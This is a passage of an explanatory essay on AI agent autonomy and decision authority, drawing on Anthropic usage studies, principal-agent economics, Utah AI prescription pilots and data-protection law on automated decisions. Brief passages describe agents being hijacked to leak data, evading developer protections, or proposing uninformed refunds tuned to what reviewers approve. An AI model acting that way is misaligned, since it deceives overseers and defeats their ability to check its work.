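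Anthropic also found that people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, compared with 67% for highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

The model affects its own autonomy too. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It may not have stopped at the right moments, and some of its questions may have been unnecessary. Still, how autonomously the system acts depends on what the developer allows, how much of that users permit, and whether the model stops before it has to.

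A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It estimates who made the decisions in each session but gives no newer approval rates. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished. They made only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

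These figures are closer to measuring discretion than autonomy, but the study allows a rough comparison of the two. Where users made over 80% of the execution decisions, Claude took about eight actions per turn. Where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16. People who left more decisions to Claude also let it run for longer, but even those who made most of the execution decisions themselves let it take several actions at a time. The shares do not show how important each decision was. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, which is a substantial part of the total and presumably the part where people are least involved.

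### What a system can do and what it may do

Agents can work alone for far longer than people usually let them. Anthropic has reported that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In the February study, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was a little over 45 minutes.

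Part of the gap exists because most requests are small and Claude finishes them quickly. It is also much easier to leave a system alone when something else will catch its mistakes. Nobody has to watch Claude write a formal proof, because a computer can check every step, but no program can check in the same way whether a refund was fair.

The February study gives another reason to think that people allow models less autonomy than the models can handle. The longest turns grew smoothly between October 2025 and January 2026, nearly doubling in length. If only the models' abilities mattered, Anthropic would have expected a jump with each new release. Anthropic suggests that users were also becoming more trusting and ambitious, and that the product was improving.

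*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes that organisations decide directly how much an AI system is allowed to do. Its five "allowed autonomy levels", nicknamed from "hands on" to "mind off", depend on how much accountability an organisation is willing to take on. At the first level, an agent acts only when someone calls on it. At the third, it carries out multi-step tasks while a person supervises and can interrupt or reverse them. At the fifth, the organisation delegates operational authority to the agent. The paper predicts that most real applications will stay within the first three levels. Under this approach, a company can give its refund agent a better model without giving the agent more freedom.

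The fifth level combines being "mind off" with having authority to make decisions, but a payroll program can be "mind off" without any authority to decide what anyone earns.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, software tools and surroundings. The developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed. To find an agent's level, testers would first have it attempt a set of tasks with no help, and count it as level 5 if it reached a chosen success rate. Otherwise, they would add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it succeeded.

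This test does not fully achieve Feng and colleagues' aim of separating autonomy from capability. An agent can fail the first round because it stops to ask permission or because it lacks the skill to do the task. Testers would need to examine each failure to know which was the cause.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people rise as people give up control. They rank systems by how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses which branch of the program to follow, which functions to run, and whether to keep going. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They call a system fully autonomous if it can do this "beyond predefined constraints".

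Mitchell and colleagues start from the fact that the language models inside today's agents make mistakes. When an agent takes many steps, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows, and actions that are safe individually can be harmful in combination. Outsiders can also hijack an agent and use it to steal confidential information. At lower levels of autonomy, developers control which code the agent can use and can block dangerous actions, such as communicating with third parties. An agent that writes its own code may get around protections that cover only what its developers foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy can bring benefits, such as greater efficiency, but they find no clear benefit in full autonomy and think that systems under partial human control offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

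They support this with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems.

The conclusion may well be right for weapons, but the argument does not show that autonomy is the source of the danger. Each step up Mitchell and colleagues' scale gives the model more power to act as well as more independence. A model that can run any code might be dangerous mainly because of what the code can do. The scale also does not account for human approval. A coding agent that writes new programs but waits for a person to approve every command seems to belong near the top, although the person could stop it at any moment. The evidence is also limited, because Mitchell and colleagues sorted benefits and risks found in research papers,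 industry surveys, news articles and marketing, and did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they make exceptions for material so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse, and for agents in closed environments, such as simulations, where their actions cannot affect the outside world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are stricter and would accept full autonomy only for a system with wholly contained effects, significantly limited capabilities and robust alignment (roughly, it reliably does what people want). These exceptions make a general ban hard to defend, but each requires someone to show that the environment is closed or that users would make the result worse.

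Anthropic argues against rules requiring people to approve every action. It expects such rules to cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and thinks it matters more that people can monitor the work and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its finding that approval becomes less common as tasks get more complex gives the conclusion some support. Its argument is not much of an objection to Mitchell and colleagues, who ask only that people always keep some control.

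The missile case suggests that approval in advance is worthwhile when a serious mistake can't be undone and people are able to check the decision first. Nobody can recall a missile by interrupting the system after launch, and in 1980 people had both the time to check and a second source of information. A $20 refund meets neither condition very well, because the loss is small and a clerk who sees only the agent's summary has nothing to compare it with. The company would probably do better to approve large payments individually and check a sample of the small ones.

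### Why autonomy does not identify a delegated agent

Autonomy alone does not make a system a delegated agent. Nobody approves the refund script's payments, but the script is a tool because managers made all its choices in advance. Anthropic's data may contain similar cases. Claude rated the autonomy and risk of tool calls from 1 to 10, and routine checks on whether computer systems were working averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Such checks probably leave little to decide.

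| System | Pays without approval | Makes choices left open by its instructions | Can move money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recommender | No | Yes, as suggestions | No |
| Refund agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refund agent with a clerk approving each payment | No | Yes | Only after approval |

Low autonomy does not make a system a tool either. If the company required a clerk to approve every payment the refund agent proposed, the agent would still decide which records to consult and what seems fair, and its instructions would leave as much open as before. If the classification depended only on autonomy, the same software would change between a tool and a delegated agent whenever someone switched automatic approval on or off.

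Approval matters because it may mean that the user is making the choices, as with a tool. A clerk who reads the complaint, checks the order and often changes the amount is choosing the refund with the software's help, but a clerk who approves whatever appears on the screen has left that choice to the software. Two companies could therefore run the same agent under the same approval rule and still differ in who chooses the refunds.

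## Who holds the right to decide, on paper and in fact

A company's rules often settle in advance who may decide something. They might let any refund clerk approve claims up to $200 and send larger ones to the head of customer service. Each of them then holds a decision right. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues point out in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) that a system's authority, meaning which decisions it may make, is separate from its autonomy, which is how independently it makes them.

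Such a rule shows who has the right to choose the refund, but someone or something else may be choosing it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. Aghion and Tirole observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, and that top executives often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions send them. A clerk who signs whatever the refund agent proposes is in much the same position as those executives.

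### The four steps of a decision

It is hard to say who makes a decision partly because a decision has several parts. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide it into four steps:

- *Initiation* is coming up with proposals.
- *Ratification* is choosing which proposals to carry out.
- *Implementation* is carrying them out.
- *Monitoring* is measuring how well the decision-makers have performed and rewarding them accordingly.

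Fama and Jensen use "decision management" for initiating and implementing decisions, because the same people usually do both. They use "decision control" for ratifying and monitoring decisions.

| Step | Script | Recommender | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Managers, when they write the rule | Model | Agent |
| Ratification | Managers, when they adopt the rule | Clerk | Agent |
| Implementation | Script | Company's payment system | Agent |
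| Monitoring | Managers, if they read the log | Managers, if they check the clerks' work | Managers, if they read the log |

The managers who wrote the script's rule ratified thousands of refunds at once. Those who set up the refund agent ratified its instructions and budget, but not any particular refund. Monitoring also changes a little with software, because nobody can usefully reward the refund agent. Managers can instead tighten its instructions, cut its budget or switch it off.

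Fama and Jensen argue that when decision-makers do not bear the financial results of their decisions, organisations survive by separating control from management. They mention auditors' advice that whoever bills customers should not also receive or record the payments. Small firms often do without this separation, but their decision-makers own most of the business, so they bear the losses from their own mistakes. The refund agent cannot own shares, so this alternative is not available for it. If it initiates, ratifies and implements every refund, the company's only remaining control is monitoring.

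This argument is about conflicts of interest, which software may not have. But a second person can also catch honest mistakes, so the separation is probably useful even if the refund agent has no interests.

Separating the steps is less useful if the person who ratifies knows too little. Fama and Jensen recommend leaving initiation to whoever has the relevant knowledge, especially when it is hard to pass on. The refund agent has read the complaint, the order history and perhaps sixty other records. A clerk who read all of them could have handled the claim herself. The agent is allowed to propose refunds because it has read more than the clerk, but that is also a reason to doubt that she can judge its proposals.

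### A model of rubber-stamping

Aghion and Tirole model this problem. A principal hires an agent to look into several possible projects, and they can carry out at most one. At the refund desk, the projects are the possible ways to settle a claim, and the clerk stands in for the company as principal.

At first, all projects look alike to both parties. Some would turn out very badly, so a party that has learned nothing would rather do nothing than pick one at random. Both then investigate. With probability E, the principal learns what every project is worth, and otherwise it learns nothing. The agent does the same with probability e.

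The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. The agent may have a different favourite, and carrying that one out gives her αB on average, where 0 < α ≤ 1. In the simplest case, only two projects are worth considering and each party gains from just one of them, so α is the chance that both prefer the same project.

If the principal keeps formal authority, there are three possible outcomes:

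- With probability E, she knows what the projects are worth and picks her favourite, which gives her B.
- With probability (1−E)e, she has learned nothing but the agent knows. He proposes his favourite and she accepts, because αB is better than nothing.
- With probability (1−E)(1−e), neither of them knows, and they do nothing.

Her expected payoff, before the cost of investigating, is therefore

EB + (1−E)eαB.

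The agent has real authority in the second case, so he makes the decision with probability (1−E)e. The principal accepts his proposal because, given how little she knows, that is the best she can do.

Some invented numbers show how far the two kinds of authority can come apart. Suppose the clerk works out the best settlement for herself in one claim out of ten (E = 0.1), the refund agent finds its preferred settlement in 95% of claims (e = 0.95), and the two agree 90% of the time (α = 0.9). Let B = 1. Then

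share of claims the agent settles = 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855,

expected payoff = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.8695.

The clerk signs all of the claims, but the agent settles 85.5% of them. The clerk settles 10%, and nobody finds an answer for the other 4.5%.

Without review, E would be 0 and the payoff would be 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. (This happens to equal the share of claims the agent settles because 1−E and α are both 0.9.) Review therefore adds 0.0145 per claim and is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. If the best settlement of a claim is worth $20 to the company, the limit is 29 cents, which covers about 44 seconds of work by a clerk who costs $24 an hour.

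### What changes the value of review

In general, review is worth E(1−αe)B. The table keeps e at 0.95 and B at 1.

| E | α | Claims the agent settles | Payoff with review | Payoff without review | Value of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 85.5% | 0.8695 | 0.8550 | 0.0145 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 47.5% | 0.9275 | 0.8550 | 0.0725 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.5% | 0.9855 | 0.8550 | 0.1305 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 85.5% | 0.5275 | 0.4750 | 0.0525 |
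| 0.5 | 0.5 | 47.5% | 0.7375 | 0.4750 | 0.2625 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 85.5% | 0.9465 | 0.9405 | 0.0060 |

The rows for E = 0.1 and E = 0.9 have the same agent and approval rule, but the clerk settles most refunds only at E = 0.9, so it is reasonable to call the system a tool only in that case.

If the clerk checks equally well, the share of claims that the agent settles does not depend on α. An agent that agrees with the company half the time settles as many claims as one that agrees 99% of the time. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal responds to a lower α by investigating more. A real clerk can do that only if she notices that the agent has got worse, which may take a long time if E = 0.1.

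The rate at which clerks overrule the agent doesn't by itself show who really decides, because a low rate may mean that the agent is good or that nobody is checking. In the simplest version of the model, the clerk overrules the agent when both know the answer and they disagree, which has probability Ee(1−α). With E = 0.1 and α = 0.9, this is 0.95% of claims. With E = 0.95 and α = 0.99, it is 0.90%. The two rates are almost the same, yet the agent settles 85.5% of claims in the first case and less than 5% in the second. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often the agent is overruled as one way to measure real authority, but they warn that the count needs a correction, since people don't propose what they expect their boss to reject. A company could estimate E more directly by adding deliberately bad proposals to the clerk's queue and seeing how many she catches.

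Another of Aghion and Tirole's formulas shows how much each part of review is worth. If the company gives the agent the final decision and the clerk helps only when the agent has no answer, the payoff is eαB + (1−e)EB = 0.86. So of the 0.0145 that review adds, 0.005 comes from claims the agent could not settle and 0.0095 from the clerk's power to overrule it. The clerk's attention is worth 0.1 on a claim the agent could not settle, but only 0.01 on a claim for which it has a proposal. A company with few clerks should therefore send them the unsettled claims first, provided the agent can identify them.

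Better agents also tend to gain more real authority, even if nobody changes the rules. Suppose the cost of checking rises with the square of E, and E = 0.1 is the best level for the current agent. If the company switches to an agent with e and α both at 0.99, the best E falls to about 0.014, and the new agent settles almost 98% of claims. Each step is sensible, but the clerk is then poorly placed to notice if the agent later gets worse.

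### What survives when the agent is software

Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, and several of their main results depend on the agent's motives. The agent in their model gets a private benefit b when his favourite project goes ahead, and he finds it costly to investigate. He therefore works until

(1−E)b = g′(e),

where g′(e) is the cost of a little more effort. The more often his boss overrules him, the less he tries. It follows that a principal can gain by giving formal authority away, because an agent whom nobody can overrule has more reason to find things out. She can even gain by taking on more subordinates than she can properly supervise, since this makes it credible that she will leave them alone.

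These results probably don't carry over to the refund agent. After a clerk changes ten of its proposals, a language model still processes the eleventh complaint as thoroughly as the first. If e stays the same whatever the clerk does, the company has no incentive-based reason to give up the right to make the final decision. Keeping that right is worth Ee(1−α)B, which is never negative, though using it may not be worthwhile. Aghion and Tirole's other reason for delegating, that people will accept lower pay in return for control over things they care about, also has no obvious counterpart for a language model.

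The results about the principal still hold, because they depend only on what she knows and how much effort it takes her to find out more. She rubber-stamps proposals when she knows too little to judge them, and she checks each subordinate less carefully when she has more of them or when the decision is urgent. A company that gives one clerk 400 proposals a day to review, with a target of answering each customer within the hour, has increased the agent's real authority, even if it did not intend to.

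An agent's provider may have its own interests, as with the shopping agent that favours a seller its provider has a deal with. This lowers α even if the software has no motives. If the company trains the refund agent on the clerks' past approvals, review does affect what the agent proposes, though by a different route from the one in the model. The agent may learn to propose whatever clerks tend to sign.

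A more serious difference is that the human agent in the model admits when he has learned nothing, because a random choice could hurt him. A bad refund doesn't hurt the refund agent, so it may propose one even when it has learned nothing. Suppose it does this in the 5% of claims where it has no answer, and the clerk can't tell these proposals from the others. If each one costs the company 10 when it goes through, review is worth 0.0645 per claim, more than four times as much as before. If a bad proposal cost more than about 17, the clerk should reject every proposal she can't check.

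The clerk also differs from the principal in the model, who both does the checking and gets the benefit. The clerk does the checking but the company benefits, so she has reason to check less than the company would like. The problem of effort therefore remains for the human, though it drops out of the model for the agent. Requiring a second signature may not help much. Aghion and Tirole show that when several principals share the return from a project, each has less reason to investigate because another might do it. This can reduce checking overall, depending on how quickly the burden of checking rises.

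### Limiting what the agent may choose

A principal who cannot judge each choice can still restrict the agent's options. The economist Bengt Holmström modelled this in work that began in the 1970s. In his model, the principal knows less than the agent, so she names a set of permitted actions and lets the agent choose among them. A spending cap or a list of things an AI system may do defines such a set.

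Suppose the right refund is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, and only the agent can tell what it is. The company's loss is the square of the error, so large errors count disproportionately. With no cap, the agent always pays $10 too much, and the loss is 100. The best cap is $90. The agent still overpays by $10 on claims worth up to $80. It pays $90 on all the others, which is too much for some and too little for others but right on average. The expected loss falls to about 87.

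The cap helps only a little because it doesn't reduce the overpayment on four out of five claims. To fix that, the company would have to change the agent's preferences, for instance by rewriting its instructions. Caps are much better at preventing rare, large errors, such as a $9,000 refund for a kettle.

A limit may not be enough if the agent's preferences are too far from the principal's. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) cites the economist Wouter Dessein for the condition that delegation is efficient only when those preferences are close enough. In the refund example, a company that kept the decision and knew nothing about individual claims would do best to pay everyone $50, for an expected loss of about 833. Letting the agent choose without a cap does better as long as the agent overpays by less than about $29, so even a quite biased agent can be worth using if the principal would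 otherwise decide without information.

Aghion and Tirole distinguish options that the principal knows to be bad from those that turn out to be bad later. The principal should rule out the first kind in advance and keep a veto for the second. For example, a company could bar the refund agent from paying any account that did not make the purchase, while a manager keeps the power to stop a pattern of refunds that nobody predicted. Such limits work even if no clerk understands the individual claims. The payment system has to enforce them too, because an agent's credentials may allow more than the written rules do.

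### Authority over the list of options

A system can also gain real authority by choosing the options that people see. Suppose the recommender offers the clerk three choices for each complaint: a $10 voucher, a $15 voucher or an apology. The clerk may feel that she is deciding because she picks one every time, but the recommender has already ruled out cash. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the clerk ratifies the decision, but the recommender initiates it and so limits what she can ratify.

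Park argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority, even if managers still sign off on the decision. He adds that the company using the system may not control those options either. The vendor first trains the model towards certain values, the company then writes prompts and designs workflows, and finally employees ask it questions. Park calls this "stacked delegation", because the company delegates to a system whose limits someone else has set.

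His experiments test the part of this argument about vendors. He gave language models 20 business scenarios with two options each, and examined whether a legitimate change in circumstances, such as a crisis, would make them switch options. Meta's Llama was much less able to switch after the vendor's training than before. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude were at least about as rigid. In a separate task, the training also changed how much weight Llama's recommendations gave to different stakeholders.

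Park measures rigidity by how far a model's behaviour must move from its default before it favours the other option. If the model recommends option B 90% of the time by default, the required distance is 0.51 on his scale, which comes from information theory. The distance rises to 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. He assumes that vendors fix how far a model can move, and that better prompts can only move it up to that limit.

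This is decent evidence that a company can't always talk a model out of its recommendation, but the experiments involved no managers, so they don't show whether managers follow it. Park recognises that some rigidity is desirable, since the training that makes a model hard to move on a legitimate trade-off may also stop it from recommending something dangerous. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who has learned what every option is worth can pick one that the agent left out. Control of the menu therefore matters most when the person choosing knows little beyond what is on it. The refund company could reduce the recommender's influence by having clerks read the complaint and write down an amount before they see any suggestions, though this would take longer than 44 seconds.

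### Widening authority as evidence accumulates

Companies rarely know E, e or α when they start using a system, so it makes sense to begin with close review and relax it later. Sebastian, Weill and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, interviewed executives at nine large companies and recommend allocating decisions by how ambiguous they are and how much harm a mistake would do. Companies can automate clear, low-risk decisions while a person watches for patterns, but people should lead on ambiguous, high-risk ones. At One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company with more than fifty AI agents, marketing teams check the customer lists an agent draws up before launching a campaign. The teams may give the agent more autonomy as they come to trust it.

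Refunds can be hard to sort because "fair" is ambiguous and the risk is low for one $20 claim but considerable for a year of them. The briefing relies on what executives told the researchers and does not compare results between companies that allocated decisions differently.

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a formal way to adjust authority. The organisation carries out a weighted average of the AI system's recommendation and one from an independently validated source:

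action = w × (AI recommendation) + (1−w) × (reference recommendation).

The weight w given to the system's proposal runs from 0 to 1, and the organisation revises it as it learns how reliable the system is. If the refund agent proposes $30, the usual rule gives $20, and w is 0.4, the customer gets $24. Dixon separates the system's stated confidence from the evidence of its reliability, which seems right, since a system can be confident and wrong.

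Dixon compared this method with five simpler policies, including a fixed weight and a threshold based on the system's stated confidence. In simulations, the adaptive method scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler policy that quickly fell back on the reference did better. The comparison favoured the adaptive method, which is designed to maximise the kind of score Dixon used. Averaging also works only for decisions about amounts, so a doctor who is unsure which system to trust can't prescribe 40% of one cream and 60% of another.

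For decisions like that, an organisation can change who reviews a case and when. Utah began doing this in October 2026 in a pilot with Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages in which a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, counts the stages in prescriptions instead of patients. She reports that the app analyses photographs of the patient's face and their medical history, and that patients with severe or complex acne go to a doctor.

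In the first stage, the AI proposes a treatment and the physician approves it. From the second stage on, the AI both proposes and approves treatments, and the physician only monitors. The pilot covers only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, so the AI's options stay narrow at every stage.

Reviewing decisions afterward gives a physician less control than approving them beforehand, even if she reviews every case. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who can reverse a decision once it is under way, but only at a cost. She overrules the agent when the stakes exceed that cost, and lets smaller mistakes stand. They call this contingent delegation and place it between keeping formal authority and giving it away. Under what they call full delegation, the principal can't overrule the agent at all, so an agent whose authority can be revoked has less than full delegation. A physician who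 reviews a prescription for a mild cream a day later and disagrees with it may reasonably decide that it isn't worth contacting the patient. With a more dangerous drug, the patient might already have been harmed.

The thresholds of 100 and 500 patients would reveal common problems but would probably miss rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake with one in every 1,000 patients, the chance of seeing no such mistake would be 90% among the first 100 patients and 61% among the first 500. A run of approvals in the first stage also wouldn't show that the physicians examined each case closely. Having some physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice would be more informative.

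The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) authorises the company to use the AI in a particular way and gives the AI itself no rights. It lasts twelve months and permits only the services in the company's written proposal, which the parties can change only in writing and with every party's signature. The company is fully responsible for monitoring, and its terms of service may not exclude liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. The agreement also mentions mandatory reporting and statistical validation, so the number of patients may not be the only evidence that matters.

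An earlier Utah pilot separates formal from real authority even more sharply. Since January 2026, Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients' cases as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards. In later phases the AI will decide independently, but Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic physician will still appear as the prescriber. The prescription may therefore name someone who never considered the case.

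Utah's medical licensing board challenged the pilot. Hooper Lundy (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that the state declined to suspend it, partly because licensed physicians were overseeing the current phase. That is a reasonable defence of the current phase, but it does little to justify the later ones, in which the physician's role becomes nominal. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft state law from November 2026 under which review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluated the particular output for the particular patient before the patient received it.

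## When the law counts a recommendation as the decision

A clerk who signs everything the refund agent proposes has the formal right to decide but little real authority. Her role matters under data-protection laws because they give people extra rights when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. If any human signature made a decision human, companies could easily avoid the duties that come with those rights.

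### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

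Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, reports that under 2017 guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities, a decision still counts as "solely" automated under Article 22 if a company merely has a clerk give it a token review.

Another way around the rule is to split the work between two companies. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit-scoring company that groups people with others who have similar characteristics and estimates how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as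 trade secrets. It also said it only supplied information and its business partners made the decisions.

The CJEU went through the conditions of Article 22 in turn. It held that "decision" is broad enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated profiling. As for the effect on OQ, the German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that if a lender draws strongly on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

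The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection. If the lender alone had made a decision, OQ could not demand the logic behind the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing. The lender could not explain the score either, because lenders generally do not have that information. In a later case, C-203/22, the CJEU held that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. Rijo adds that a company claiming a trade secret must now submit the claim to the authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer.

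Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about lenders. The same score from the same formula would presumably not be a decision if lenders gave it little weight. SCHUFA's legal duties therefore depend on how its customers behave, which it may not be able to observe.

The finding is also weaker evidence of reliance on the score than it looks, because a bank that examined every application carefully might still refuse nearly everyone with a low score if the score is accurate. The German court did find that the score normally determines whether and how a lender contracts with someone, which supports the case for reliance. But the CJEU did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score before the score counts as a decision.

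The ruling may not cover a recommender that a company runs for its own clerks. The CJEU was concerned about the gap that arises when one company has the formula and another deals with the customer. Here, a single company does both. If the refund company rents its recommender from a vendor that won't explain it, the case looks much more like SCHUFA's.

Regulators have an easier task when no person reviews a decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, which stopped drivers from earning. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber would appeal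 and says its policies include human reviews. Because the authority found no human involvement, the case offers little guidance on decisions that a person merely rubber-stamps.

### What a reviewer must know, do and be able to change

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The consequences are milder than in the EU, since organisations may generally make significant decisions automatically if they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health.

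The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations about which cases qualify. The most detailed account so far is *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator. The ICO published the draft for consultation in March 2026 and plans to draw on it for a statutory code.

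California regulates technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making when a business uses it to make a significant decision about a consumer. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if the business uses its output to decide without human involvement. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) notes that the state's privacy agency narrowed this definition after widespread criticism of an earlier draft. State officials approved the rules in September 2025, and the duties begin on 1 January 2027.

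| The reviewer must | EU guidance | ICO's draft guidance | California's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know | Enough to be capable of changing the decision | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | How to interpret and use the output |
| Do | Assess the case thoroughly, not as a token | Review every decision before it takes effect, considering the relevant data | Review and analyse the output and any other relevant information |
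| Be able to change | The decision | The decision, with discretion and authority to do so | The decision, on the basis of that analysis |

The EU column combines two kinds of human review. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, explains that review can determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and can also be a safeguard that the law requires. The ban on token reviews concerns the first kind. The requirement that the reviewer have authority and capability comes from EU guidance that the ICO quotes when discussing the second kind, where someone has challenged an automated decision.

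None of the three columns requires the reviewer to disagree with the system at any particular rate. This seems right, since the system's recommendations may be correct. A Dutch draft from March 2025 is stricter about how reviewers use their authority. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* describes it as requiring reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the system and to use that authority when warranted.

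The ICO wants a person involved in each decision while the outcome can still change, which would affect many ordinary arrangements. Checking a sample may be a good way to find errors, but it doesn't meet this standard. If a company makes 2,000 significant decisions a month and a clerk reviews 5% of them, the other 1,900 are solely automated. By the same standard, Utah's AI prescriptions would become solely automated in the pilot's second stage, when physicians review every case but only afterwards.

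The ICO does not count designing a system or typing in its data as meaningful involvement either. But it says a system makes no decision of its own when it merely applies a simple rule set by a person, such as when a business chooses which payment cards to accept and has software reject the rest. By contrast, a lettings platform makes decisions when it evaluates people's rental history and payment behaviour to decide who may rent.

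On this view, the refund script's decisions belong to the managers who chose its limits, which fits its classification as a tool. The view is harder to apply to SCHUFA's statistical scoring procedure, which might leave nothing to decide once it is running. The CJEU still treated the score as an automated decision. A system can therefore make decisions in the legal sense without having discretion, so the legal category doesn't exactly match the distinction between tools and delegated agents.

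The UK Act also has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An official who has a reject button but never looks at the screen has had that opportunity, so two parts of the Act can classify the same behaviour differently.

### Whether reviewers change anything

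The ICO spoke with 30 employers about their use of automated recruitment tools between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions", according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* adds that many of the employers had described their tools as decision support, although the ICO's evidence suggested there was often no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

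This is good reason to distrust the label "decision support", but interviews with 30 employers cannot show how often recruiters changed a recommendation, and "many" could mean ten employers or twenty-five. The ICO also spoke only to employers using these tools for recruitment, where a firm with thousands of applicants has an obvious motive to let software reject most of them. Clerks who see a few refund claims an hour might behave differently.

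Even an override rate would not be enough to apply the UK or California test, since the refund calculations showed that a low rate is consistent with both careful checking and almost none. A regulator would also want to know what reviewers looked at and how long they took. The ICO tells organisations to record how a person was involved, which would help if the record includes more than a name and a time.

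### The letter nobody meant to send

Data-protection law usually assumes that someone or something made a decision. In an Australian tax case, the judges disagreed about whether there had been a decision.

In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. Mr Celantano, the official handling the request, spoke to both men and agreed that Pintarich could have until the end of January to pay the tax itself. He then entered some details into a computer template, which produced a letter that was sent without his reading it. The letter stated that the office would accept A$839,115.43, roughly A$318,000 less than Pintarich owed, and described this "payout figure" as including interest.

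Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him it had issued the letter by mistake, and in 2016 it cancelled only a very small part of the interest. He argued that the office had already made its decision in the letter and could not make another.

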